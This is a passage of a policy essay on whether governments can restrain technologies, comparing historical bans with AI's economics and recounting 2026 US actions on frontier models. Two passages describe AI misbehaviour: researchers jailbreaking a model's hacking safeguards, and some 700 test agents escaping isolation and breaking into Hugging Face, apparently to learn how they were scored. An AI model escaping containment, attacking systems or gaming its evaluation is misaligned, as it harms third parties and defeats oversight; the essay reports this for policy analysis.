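A warning shot, meaning an accident or near miss that changes what people believe about a danger, can make restraint politically possible. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite Tuskegee. Korzekwa notes that such events may have caused the opposition, or may just be useful to people who already opposed the technology for other reasons. A crisis also makes governments consider unusually radical proposals, but Hatz finds that most of these fail, as Baruch's plan for atomic energy did. Opposition doesn't always need a disaster. Europeans turned against GM crops in the late 1990s after publicity about mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved a GM crop.

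The last condition is how much cheating an agreement can survive. To someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are probably about twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents most plants achieves most of its purpose. In 2021 and 2022 an independent researcher secretly released small amounts of sulphur dioxide over Britain, with little effect on the climate or the wider restraint on geoengineering. But when a single copy of a technology is enough to cause the harm, a rule that works 95% of the time may achieve almost nothing. Punishing violators afterwards, as in the formal model, also works only if they have not already gained a permanent advantage.

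### Eleven cases compared

The table applies these conditions to eleven cases. The entries are judgements based on the histories in earlier sections and the arms-control cases above.

| Case | Who captures the value | Substitute | Who must comply | Visible? | Stage when restraint began | Warning shot | Would one violation defeat it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Chemical firms, modestly | Soon available | Few producers | Yes, in the air | Mass use | Ozone hole | No | Held worldwide |
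| Battleship limits, 1922 | Navies | Cruisers, in part | Five powers | Yes | Mature | Costly arms race | No | Held about 14 years |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | States | Allies' protection, for some | Dozens of states | Partly | After first use | Hiroshima | No | Mostly held |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Utilities, in part | Fossil fuels, imports | One country | Yes | In use | Chernobyl | No | Held nationally |
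| Growing GM crops in the EU | Seed firms, farmers | Ordinary crops | EU states | Yes | Early sales | None | No | Mostly held |
| Outdoor geoengineering tests | Almost nobody | Emission cuts, in part | Few teams | Usually | Before trials | None | No | Mostly held |
| Cloning people | Few customers | Other fertility treatment | Many clinics | Poorly | Before first use | None | No | Held so far |
| Biological weapons | Armies, doubtfully | Nuclear weapons | All states | Poorly | Working weapons | None | Possibly | Failed in the Soviet Union |
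| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Navies | None as good | Naval powers | Yes | In use | First World War | Yes, by provoking reprisals | Failed |
| British machinery exports | Manufacturers | Hand methods, much dearer | Thousands of people | Poorly | In use | None | Yes, through copying | Failed |
| American encryption exports | Software firms, users | Weaker encryption | Anyone with a computer | Poorly | In use | None | Yes, through copying | Failed |

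The best way to separate the cases is by whether a single violation would have defeated the purpose of the restraint. It would not have in any of the seven cases where restraint held, but it would or might have in the four failures. Hindsight probably exaggerates this pattern. If North Korea had used a nuclear weapon, people would say that one violation had been enough to defeat the policy. The pattern also depends on what counts as success, since someone who wanted no nuclear-armed states would consider nine a failure.

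Visibility and the number of actors help explain whether restraint held, but they are less decisive. Navies could hardly hide their attacks on merchant ships, and only a few countries had large submarine fleets, yet restraint collapsed. The bans on cloning people have held, although a clinic could break them in secret. Early restraint and warning shots explain the least. Governments restricted CFCs and nuclear power even after people had come to depend on them, and the rules on submarines failed even though submarines had sunk thousands of ships in the First World War.

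### Did poor economics do most of the work?

A commenter on *What does it take to ban a thing* asks whether regulation has ever held back a technology that "spits out piles of gold" and has no substitute providing at least 90% of the value without most of the harm. On this view, governments give up technologies that were not worth much to anyone powerful, and then credit caution for the result. Nuclear power is a common example, because it supplies only about a twentieth of the electricity even in China, where the government strongly supports it.

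The economic explanation fits nine of the eleven cases in the table, if protection by an ally counts as a substitute for having nuclear weapons. Restraint held when few people wanted to clone a child, when no company could sell a cooler climate, and when Italians could burn gas or buy electricity from France. It failed for submarines, spinning machines and strong encryption, which were very valuable to the people who had them.

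Two cases do not fit this pattern. The Soviet Union built a huge secret biological weapons programme, partly because its scientists wanted the money, even though the weapons had doubtful military value and it had nuclear weapons. Battleships were extremely valuable, but the treaty limits on them lasted until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936. An economist could explain this by pointing out that the limits saved every navy money, but this explanation implies that states can profitably restrain a valuable technology if they do it together.

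Poor economics can also result from restraint. American reactors were expensive partly because of regulation, and the agreement to phase out CFCs created much of the market for substitutes. Someone who looks only at the final prices will conclude that the restrained technology was never attractive.

Some governments have accepted clear losses to restrain a technology. Austria and Germany gave up finished reactors, and France banned GM maize that its farmers were already planting. Poor economics cannot explain these decisions, but each country had a tolerable alternative, and the technology continued abroad.

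A narrower version of the objection still holds. None of the eleven cases is a worldwide halt to a civilian technology that was making its owners very rich and had no good substitute. CFCs come closest, but they were a small part of their makers' business. Anyone who proposes such a halt for AI therefore has no close precedent to cite. This does not prove that one is impossible, because governments have seldom tried to impose one together.

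### Why the cases cannot give a probability for AI

Restraint held in seven of the eleven cases, or 64%, but that figure can't be used to estimate the chance of restraining AI, because it depends on who chose the cases and what they counted as one case. If we added the 40 or so prohibitions that Kevin Kelly lists in The Technium, counting them all as failures and assuming none is already in the table, the success rate would fall to 7 out of 51, or about 14%.

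Another defensible way of counting the same history gives the opposite impression. Maas reports that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Suppose there were 35, of which ten produced a bomb. If we count each programme separately instead of using the table's single entry for nuclear weapons, restraint held in 31 of 45 cases, or 69%.

Eleven cases are also too few to show how much each condition matters. Even with only two possible values each, the seven conditions can combine in 128 ways, and the cases cover at most eleven. Several conditions also tend to occur together. A technology that needs large factories is usually easy to see and has few producers, so the table cannot show which of these made restraint easier. The cases influenced one another, too. Chernobyl, for example, changed nuclear policy in several countries at once, so counting each country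 separately would exaggerate the evidence.

AI Impacts notes that most of the global pauses it knows of have lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about whether a government could sustain one for centuries. Heninger thinks a very long pause would depend less on police powers than on persuading each new generation that the institution enforcing it was worth keeping.

Vermeer quotes Maas's warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half", and suggests different models for AI under different conditions. If dangerous AI needs expensive, trackable equipment and governments agree that it could cause a catastrophe, he thinks something like nuclear inspections might work. If people can build it cheaply on ordinary computers, he expects aggressive controls to fail, as they did for encryption, and would rely more on norms among researchers, as in genetic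 engineering. If the risks are small, he would leave most of the rules to the private sector, as governments did with the internet.

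## Is AI too valuable for governments to stop?

Many people expect AI to be so profitable and so hard to replace that past halts offer no close precedent for stopping it. Their argument from wealth has four steps:

1. AI will bring very large gains.
2. The people who receive the gains will spend money to protect them.
3. Governments will come to depend on the gains.
4. Attempts to restrain AI will therefore fail.

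### What AI earns and what investors expect it to earn

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Companies usually calculate this informal figure by extending the revenue of a recent month or quarter over a whole year. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the figure had hardly changed in two months and was about 20% lower than OpenAI had expected. Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

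If we multiply Anthropic's figure by four and add OpenAI's, the two companies' combined revenue is about $118 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of US GDP. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put their combined run rate at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Revenue therefore grew much more slowly in the autumn than it had up to the summer.

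Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reliably makes a profit. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it had to rent expensive compute on short contracts. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

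Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026) report in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* that analysts expect five companies that build data centres (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to make capital investments of $892 billion in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027. A year earlier, the forecast for 2026 was $465 billion. Some of the money will go on things other than AI, and the five companies also earn income from their own AI products. Even so, $892 billion is more than seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic together take in, so spending on this scale makes sense only if income from AI grows several times over.

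Investors are betting that AI will be very valuable. Anthropic sold shares in November at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and by 4 December the shares had risen 45%, valuing it at roughly $2.2 trillion, or about 32 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic has also committed to $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute. But Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, a note from an investment firm, puts the financial benefit so far to American companies in other industries at zero. That estimate may be too harsh, because a company can take years to reorganise its work around a new tool, but it suggests that most of the gains are still only expected.

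If a government stopped companies from training larger models, they could still sell their existing ones and would keep much of their current income for a while. They would lose more in expected future income, which accounts for most of the value of their shares, so AI's defenders have much more at stake than current revenue. But those expectations can also collapse even if no regulator intervenes, and the defenders would then lose some of their wealth anyway.

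### Could regulation hold off an AI boom?

Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate how large the economic gains could be if AI learned to do most human work. They call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, an economy becomes almost fourteen times as large in a decade, whereas at 3% it grows by about a third.

A country cannot quickly produce more human workers, but it could add AI workers by buying more chips. The extra workers would raise output, and the country could spend part of that output on still more chips. In the simplest version of the model, which leaves out any further technical progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if

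*c* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

Here *c* is the cost of an AI system that does the work of one person, and *s* is the share of its output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate *c* at $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does. That would require *s* to be about 20%, which is normal for a Western country. But some estimates of the brain's computing are ten times higher, which would raise *c* to $150,000 and require the economy to invest everything it produced. If chip prices kept halving every two and a half years, *c* would fall back to $15,000 in about eight years.

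The model also assumes that AI can do the work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

They take regulation seriously as an obstacle. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that a government could find the data centre and impose limits or extra costs on the largest runs. It could also require humans to supervise AI in places such as courts and hospitals, or interpret copyright law so that developers lost access to much of their training data. A frightening accident might create support for such rules.

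Erdil and Besiroglu have other reasons, besides Britain's failed export bans, to doubt that regulation would block explosive growth. They argue that the possible gains are so large that governments would be tempted to allow AI and companies to evade the rules, and that better AI might also bring a military advantage. Algorithmic progress would also make enforcement harder, because developers could reach the same ability with less compute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how long algorithmic efficiency takes to double, nine months and 16 months. Over ten years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to about 1/10,000 of its original level at the faster rate, or 1/180 at the slower one. A rule that at first applied to a few large companies would eventually have to cover a great many people.

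For these reasons they expect AI regulation to resemble the imperfect control of nuclear weapons more than the regulation of nuclear power. The comparison is less discouraging than they suggest, since only nine states have nuclear weapons after eighty years. But if one large country allowed full automation, the boom could begin there.

Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could keep economic growth at its usual rate for several decades, and they accept that it may delay an AI-driven boom. A government that wants five or ten years to make AI safer needs only a temporary delay, so it can agree with most of their argument and still regulate.

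### How money becomes influence

On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI. The order would have let developers voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support, and technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony.

Trump indefinitely postponed signing the AI executive order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a last-minute campaign led by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Sacks called the president that day, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced AI. Sacks had reportedly said earlier in the week that he would not oppose the order, but he then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like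 a licensing system and slow releases, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

This is good evidence that a few wealthy people can stop even a mild rule. It is weaker evidence that the industry as a whole will defeat regulation, because two of the leading developers were on the other side. Money may not have persuaded Trump, who said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. His administration was also willing to restrict a valuable product when it saw a security threat. At about the same time, according to press reports, the White House was preventing Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems.

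AI companies and investors also spend money on elections. In August 2025, donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums are large for American politics, but the five companies building most of the data centres spend about $100 million an hour on capital investment, so AI's defenders could easily afford to spend many times more on politics.

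### Do governments already depend on AI?

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in a year. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at a rate of 12.7%, largely because of AI. Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well". A president who campaigns on growth has a reason not to interfere with AI when it is the main source of that growth.

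Estimates of AI's share of that growth differ widely. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes about 1.3 of the economy's roughly 2 percentage points of growth over three quarters to AI investment. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put the share at about a third. The economist Menzie Chinn's estimate is much lower. He calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added.

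The figure can be this low because GDP counts only what a country produces. Suppose a company buys $100 of servers that contain $80 of imported chips. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $80, so GDP rises by only $20. If the company cancelled the order, GDP would fall by $20, not $100. Chinn's method is therefore the better guide to what the United States would lose directly if AI investment stopped, although it does not separate out data-centre construction, which employs many Americans.

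AI also affects the economy indirectly, through the stock market. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that consumers are spending more because their shares have gained value, and that the economy is vulnerable to a collapse of what he calls the AI bubble. On 4 December, after the news that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell by 12%. Nvidia's fell by 8%, though its chief executive had also just faced a Senate hearing. If governments announced a halt to frontier training and investors believed them, the fall would probably be much larger, and people with pensions invested in shares would notice the loss.

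Some of the damage would be temporary. Baker reports that AI construction is taking workers from other projects, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Home building is shrinking too. If AI companies built less, other employers could hire some of those workers, though not immediately. If a government limited only the training of new models, companies would still have a reason to build data centres, because they also need compute to run existing models.

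Slok and colleagues estimate, partly from forecasts, that spending on AI infrastructure will average 1.9% of American GDP a year from 2022 to 2029. The figures were 2.3% for railways in the late nineteenth century and 1.1% for the telecommunications boom around 2000. The telecommunications boom ended in a crash, but the recession of 2001 was mild. An economy can recover from the end of such a boom, but an elected government seems unlikely to end one deliberately unless it fears that letting it continue would be worse.

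### A few winners and a worried public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot to gain usually organise better than large groups whose members each have a little to lose. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $5 billion each and benefit 250 million adults by $400 each. The public would gain $100 billion and the companies would lose $50 billion, so the rule would be worth having. But hardly anyone would give up a weekend to campaign for $400, while each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat the rule.

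AI partly fits this pattern. Its shareholders and employees are organised and rich, while the risk of an accident is spread across everyone. But the public is already worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted in late September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and only 8% said too slowly.

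In the same poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Most also thought it highly important to grow the economy, so the poll does not show that they would accept a recession in exchange for slower AI.

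People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting a government to stop it, or without caring enough to change their vote. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, so they have no obvious candidate to support. The day after Trump listened to Sacks and shelved his order, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a poll of Republican voters. In it, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security.

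Public opinion matters more when people have a particular grievance. Many people object to data centres near their homes, and the issue featured in several major races before the November midterm elections. A serious accident could create a similar grievance about frontier AI. Public concern alone has not defeated AI's defenders, but they would have little protection if AI suddenly became the main issue in an election.

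### Earlier losses, and the cost of an accident

Societies have gone without very valuable technologies before. If AI Impacts' estimates for nuclear power and geoengineering are even roughly right, a large total benefit does not guarantee that a technology goes ahead. But hardly anyone could have turned those benefits into profit, whereas AI companies are already selling their product.

AI developers, like other innovators, capture only part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the total value of their inventions, and that customers had received most of the rest through lower prices. AI developers also compete on price. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If AI developers also kept 2%, and AI brought the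 world $10 trillion in benefits a year, they would receive $200 billion a year, enough to pay for a great deal of lobbying.

A government also has to consider what it could lose by going ahead. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what a major AI accident would cost, but COVID-19 offers a comparison. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting deaths and illness as well as lost output. Suppose that slowing AI for a year would cost the country 1% of its GDP, or about $320 billion. The slowdown would be worth the money if it reduced the chance of a disaster on that scale by more than 2 percentage points. Someone who thinks such disasters are very unlikely, or that a slowdown would do little to prevent them, will conclude that it is too expensive, and knowing the size of AI revenue won't resolve that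 disagreement.

An AI company could not pay for a $16 trillion disaster either. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, less than 1% of that amount. Its shareholders could lose their entire investment, but other people would bear nearly all of the remaining loss. A company in that position has a reason to take risks that society would refuse.

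### The value of keeping the option to stop

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo ask how a government should regulate such a company. In their model, learning comes from both building and waiting, and the company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology. The company either receives an outsized share of the gains or ignores some of the harm to others.

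A two-year example shows how the company's interests can differ from society's. Suppose a new AI model has an 80% chance of being safe. At full scale, a safe model benefits society by 100 a year and a dangerous one harms it by 300 a year. Nobody can withdraw the model after release. The company receives 30% of any benefit but pays for only 5% of any harm. Assume for now that a year of testing, or a year of release at one-tenth of full scale, would reveal whether the model is safe. The table gives the expected value of each plan, ignoring interest.

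| Plan | Society, year 1 | Society, year 2 | Society, total | Company, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release fully at once | 20 | 20 | 40 | 42 |
| Release at one-tenth scale, then decide | 2 | 74 | 76 | 25.8 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 0 | 80 | 80 | 24 |

Immediate release is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 in each year, so a government that compared it only with a permanent ban would approve it. But if the company waits, it can test the model first and release it in the second year only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. Waiting gives up 20 in the first year and avoids an expected loss of 60 in the second. A small release does almost as well as waiting, but society is stuck with a small amount of harm if the model turns out to be dangerous.

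The company ranks the three plans in the opposite order because other people bear most of the harm, not because it keeps 30% of the benefits. If it also had to bear 30% of the harm, the plans would be worth 12, 22.8 and 24 to it, and it would choose to wait.

If a year of testing taught people nothing, waiting would be the worst of the three plans, worth only 20, and a small release would be best. If testing had a chance *q* of exposing a dangerous model, waiting would be worth 20 + 60*q*, which would beat immediate full release only if *q* was more than one in three. People who disagree about pausing AI often disagree about *q*. Some think researchers can learn to make advanced AI safe by studying today's models, while others think researchers have to build the advanced models first.

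Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend what they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology at each date and changes it as evidence comes in. If the regulator can discover the danger only through use, as in the small release above, the limit would be one-tenth of full scale in the first year. The regulator would then lift the limit if the model proved safe and otherwise keep it.

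Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants. The company is biased towards speed, so when it chooses to go slower than the limit, society benefits too. The regulator therefore only has to stop the company from going too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among policies with this guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is the only one that a regulator acting for the public would never have a reason to abandon later.

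Waiting is more valuable if engineers can use the time to make the technology safer, and the model can include this benefit. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say that AI needs a limit now. In June 2026 they wrote that a well-known 2023 open letter asking for a pause in the largest AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not yet caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

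The model assumes that the regulator acts for the public, which anyone making the argument from wealth would dispute. Real regulators face lobbying, which is likely to grow with the technology. Each increase in scale brings in more revenue, and more shareholders and customers who will object if the regulator later wants to stop. In the example, technical obstacles prevent anyone from withdrawing a dangerous AI model, but a government might find it just as hard to withdraw a profitable one for political reasons. If so, governments have more reason to set a limit early, before much of the expected income arrives.

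## Have governments already slowed or stopped any frontier AI?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

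In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig said it knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model.

### Why the government acted

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable was for the public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

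Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other people could repeat most of its tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the danger.

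### The legal power

The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

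The department often sends private "is informed" letters of this kind to companies that export chips. Those letters usually concern particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). But the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user receives answers but never sees the model's weights. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on a huge number of its answers, a method called distillation. But the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside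 the United States already exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can, with much effort, work out the original code from it.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

### The terms of the settlement

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Four days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic:

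- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on standards for releasing models
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to let officials test future models before release if those models were a significant advance in an area relevant to national security.

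Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Some critics suspected a political motive for the order. In February, Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. He found it absurd that officials who favoured selling advanced chips to China would bar Britons from using American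 models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes people who blamed Anthropic for the order because it had advertised how dangerous Mythos was.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process. It added that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new one.

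### Was it a halt?

The models worked, Anthropic expected to profit from them, and the government caused the stop. But the stop lasted less than three weeks, so it counts as a delay by the tests used here. The order applied to deployment, so Anthropic could still train new models, although it may have slowed the company's research by keeping foreign employees from using its best models.

The case is still some evidence against the argument that AI is too valuable to stop. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, but the company switched off its best product within hours of receiving a letter. It could do this because Fable and Mythos, unlike open-weight models, ran only on computers that it and its partners controlled.

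Italy had set a smaller precedent in March 2023, when its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, until it had improved its privacy notices and added age checks. In both cases the government wanted changes to a product and lifted the restriction when the company made them. Keeping such a product off the market entirely would have been much harder.

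### GPT-5.6 and voluntary testing

On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version of the executive order on testing that he had postponed in May. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, instead of 90. Participation is still voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licensing system, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes.

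Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had approved, though officials had not yet worked out the details. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited release on 26 June, sending officials the names of proposed customers for comment, but said this should not become the normal way to release a model.

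OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, after government testing. A White House official denied approving the launch, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". But the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, calls the result "a backdoor licensing regime".

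The limited release lasted 13 days, but the request may have delayed OpenAI by less than that. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was already planning two more weeks of people trying to break the model's safeguards.

On 4 August the White House presented its finished testing framework to the leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that those at the meeting accepted it and that the government did not plan to publish it. Gao Ya of the Chinese business news service Yicai reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models, which people can use but not download. Whether a closed model is covered depends on how good it is at hacking, and the threshold is secret.

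Five Democratic senators asked the administration which standards and legal powers it was using. They warned that customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. An analyst said the lower price of Chinese models mattered more (Gioino, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups also urged Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

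A review of up to 30 days gives officials time to find a dangerous ability and warn the people who defend computer networks. It does little to slow AI development, because the company can train its next model while it waits. If every model comes out a month late, the time between releases stays the same.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well many AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found a way to communicate, and many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and concluded that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

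The break-in was a warning because it showed that AI agents could attack another company without anyone telling them to, and it happened before OpenAI had released the model to the public. It did not show that the agents wanted power or meant to harm people, so people who already doubted the more extreme warnings about AI could go on doubting them.

### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for

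On 28 July, shortly after news of the break-in, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

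The letter argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world has no reliable way for them to do it together. It said governments should start preparing a method before they need it, because preparation takes time. It did not call for an immediate slowdown, or propose a limit, a date or a test for deciding when one was necessary.

More than 1,200 people signed within about a day, including Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The table shows a count of signatures from the first evening, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

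| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares of employees who signed are small, but they are weak evidence of what the others thought, because many may not have seen the letter in time. The seniority of the signers is better evidence that the concern was serious.

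In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter's modest request was its main strength, because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that engineers would close a bridge at once if they disagreed that way about its safety. The two men want similar things from governments, but they differ on whether a cautious statement helps bring about stronger action or makes the problem look manageable.

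Some people wanted the companies to act without waiting for Washington. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed the letter but added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate. In September, the state lawmakers behind three frontier AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Such an agreement could lead to an antitrust case like the one GE lost.

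### The White House's answer

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown, going further than the letter had. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei wanted independent auditors to check the companies, and he wanted governments to cooperate on rules. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote (quoted in Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

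Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the head of Anthropic when he urged an AI slowdown, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were less worried. Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

On 29 September Trump met the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said of AI that day (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He and the leaders then signed a voluntary accord in which the companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord adds that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

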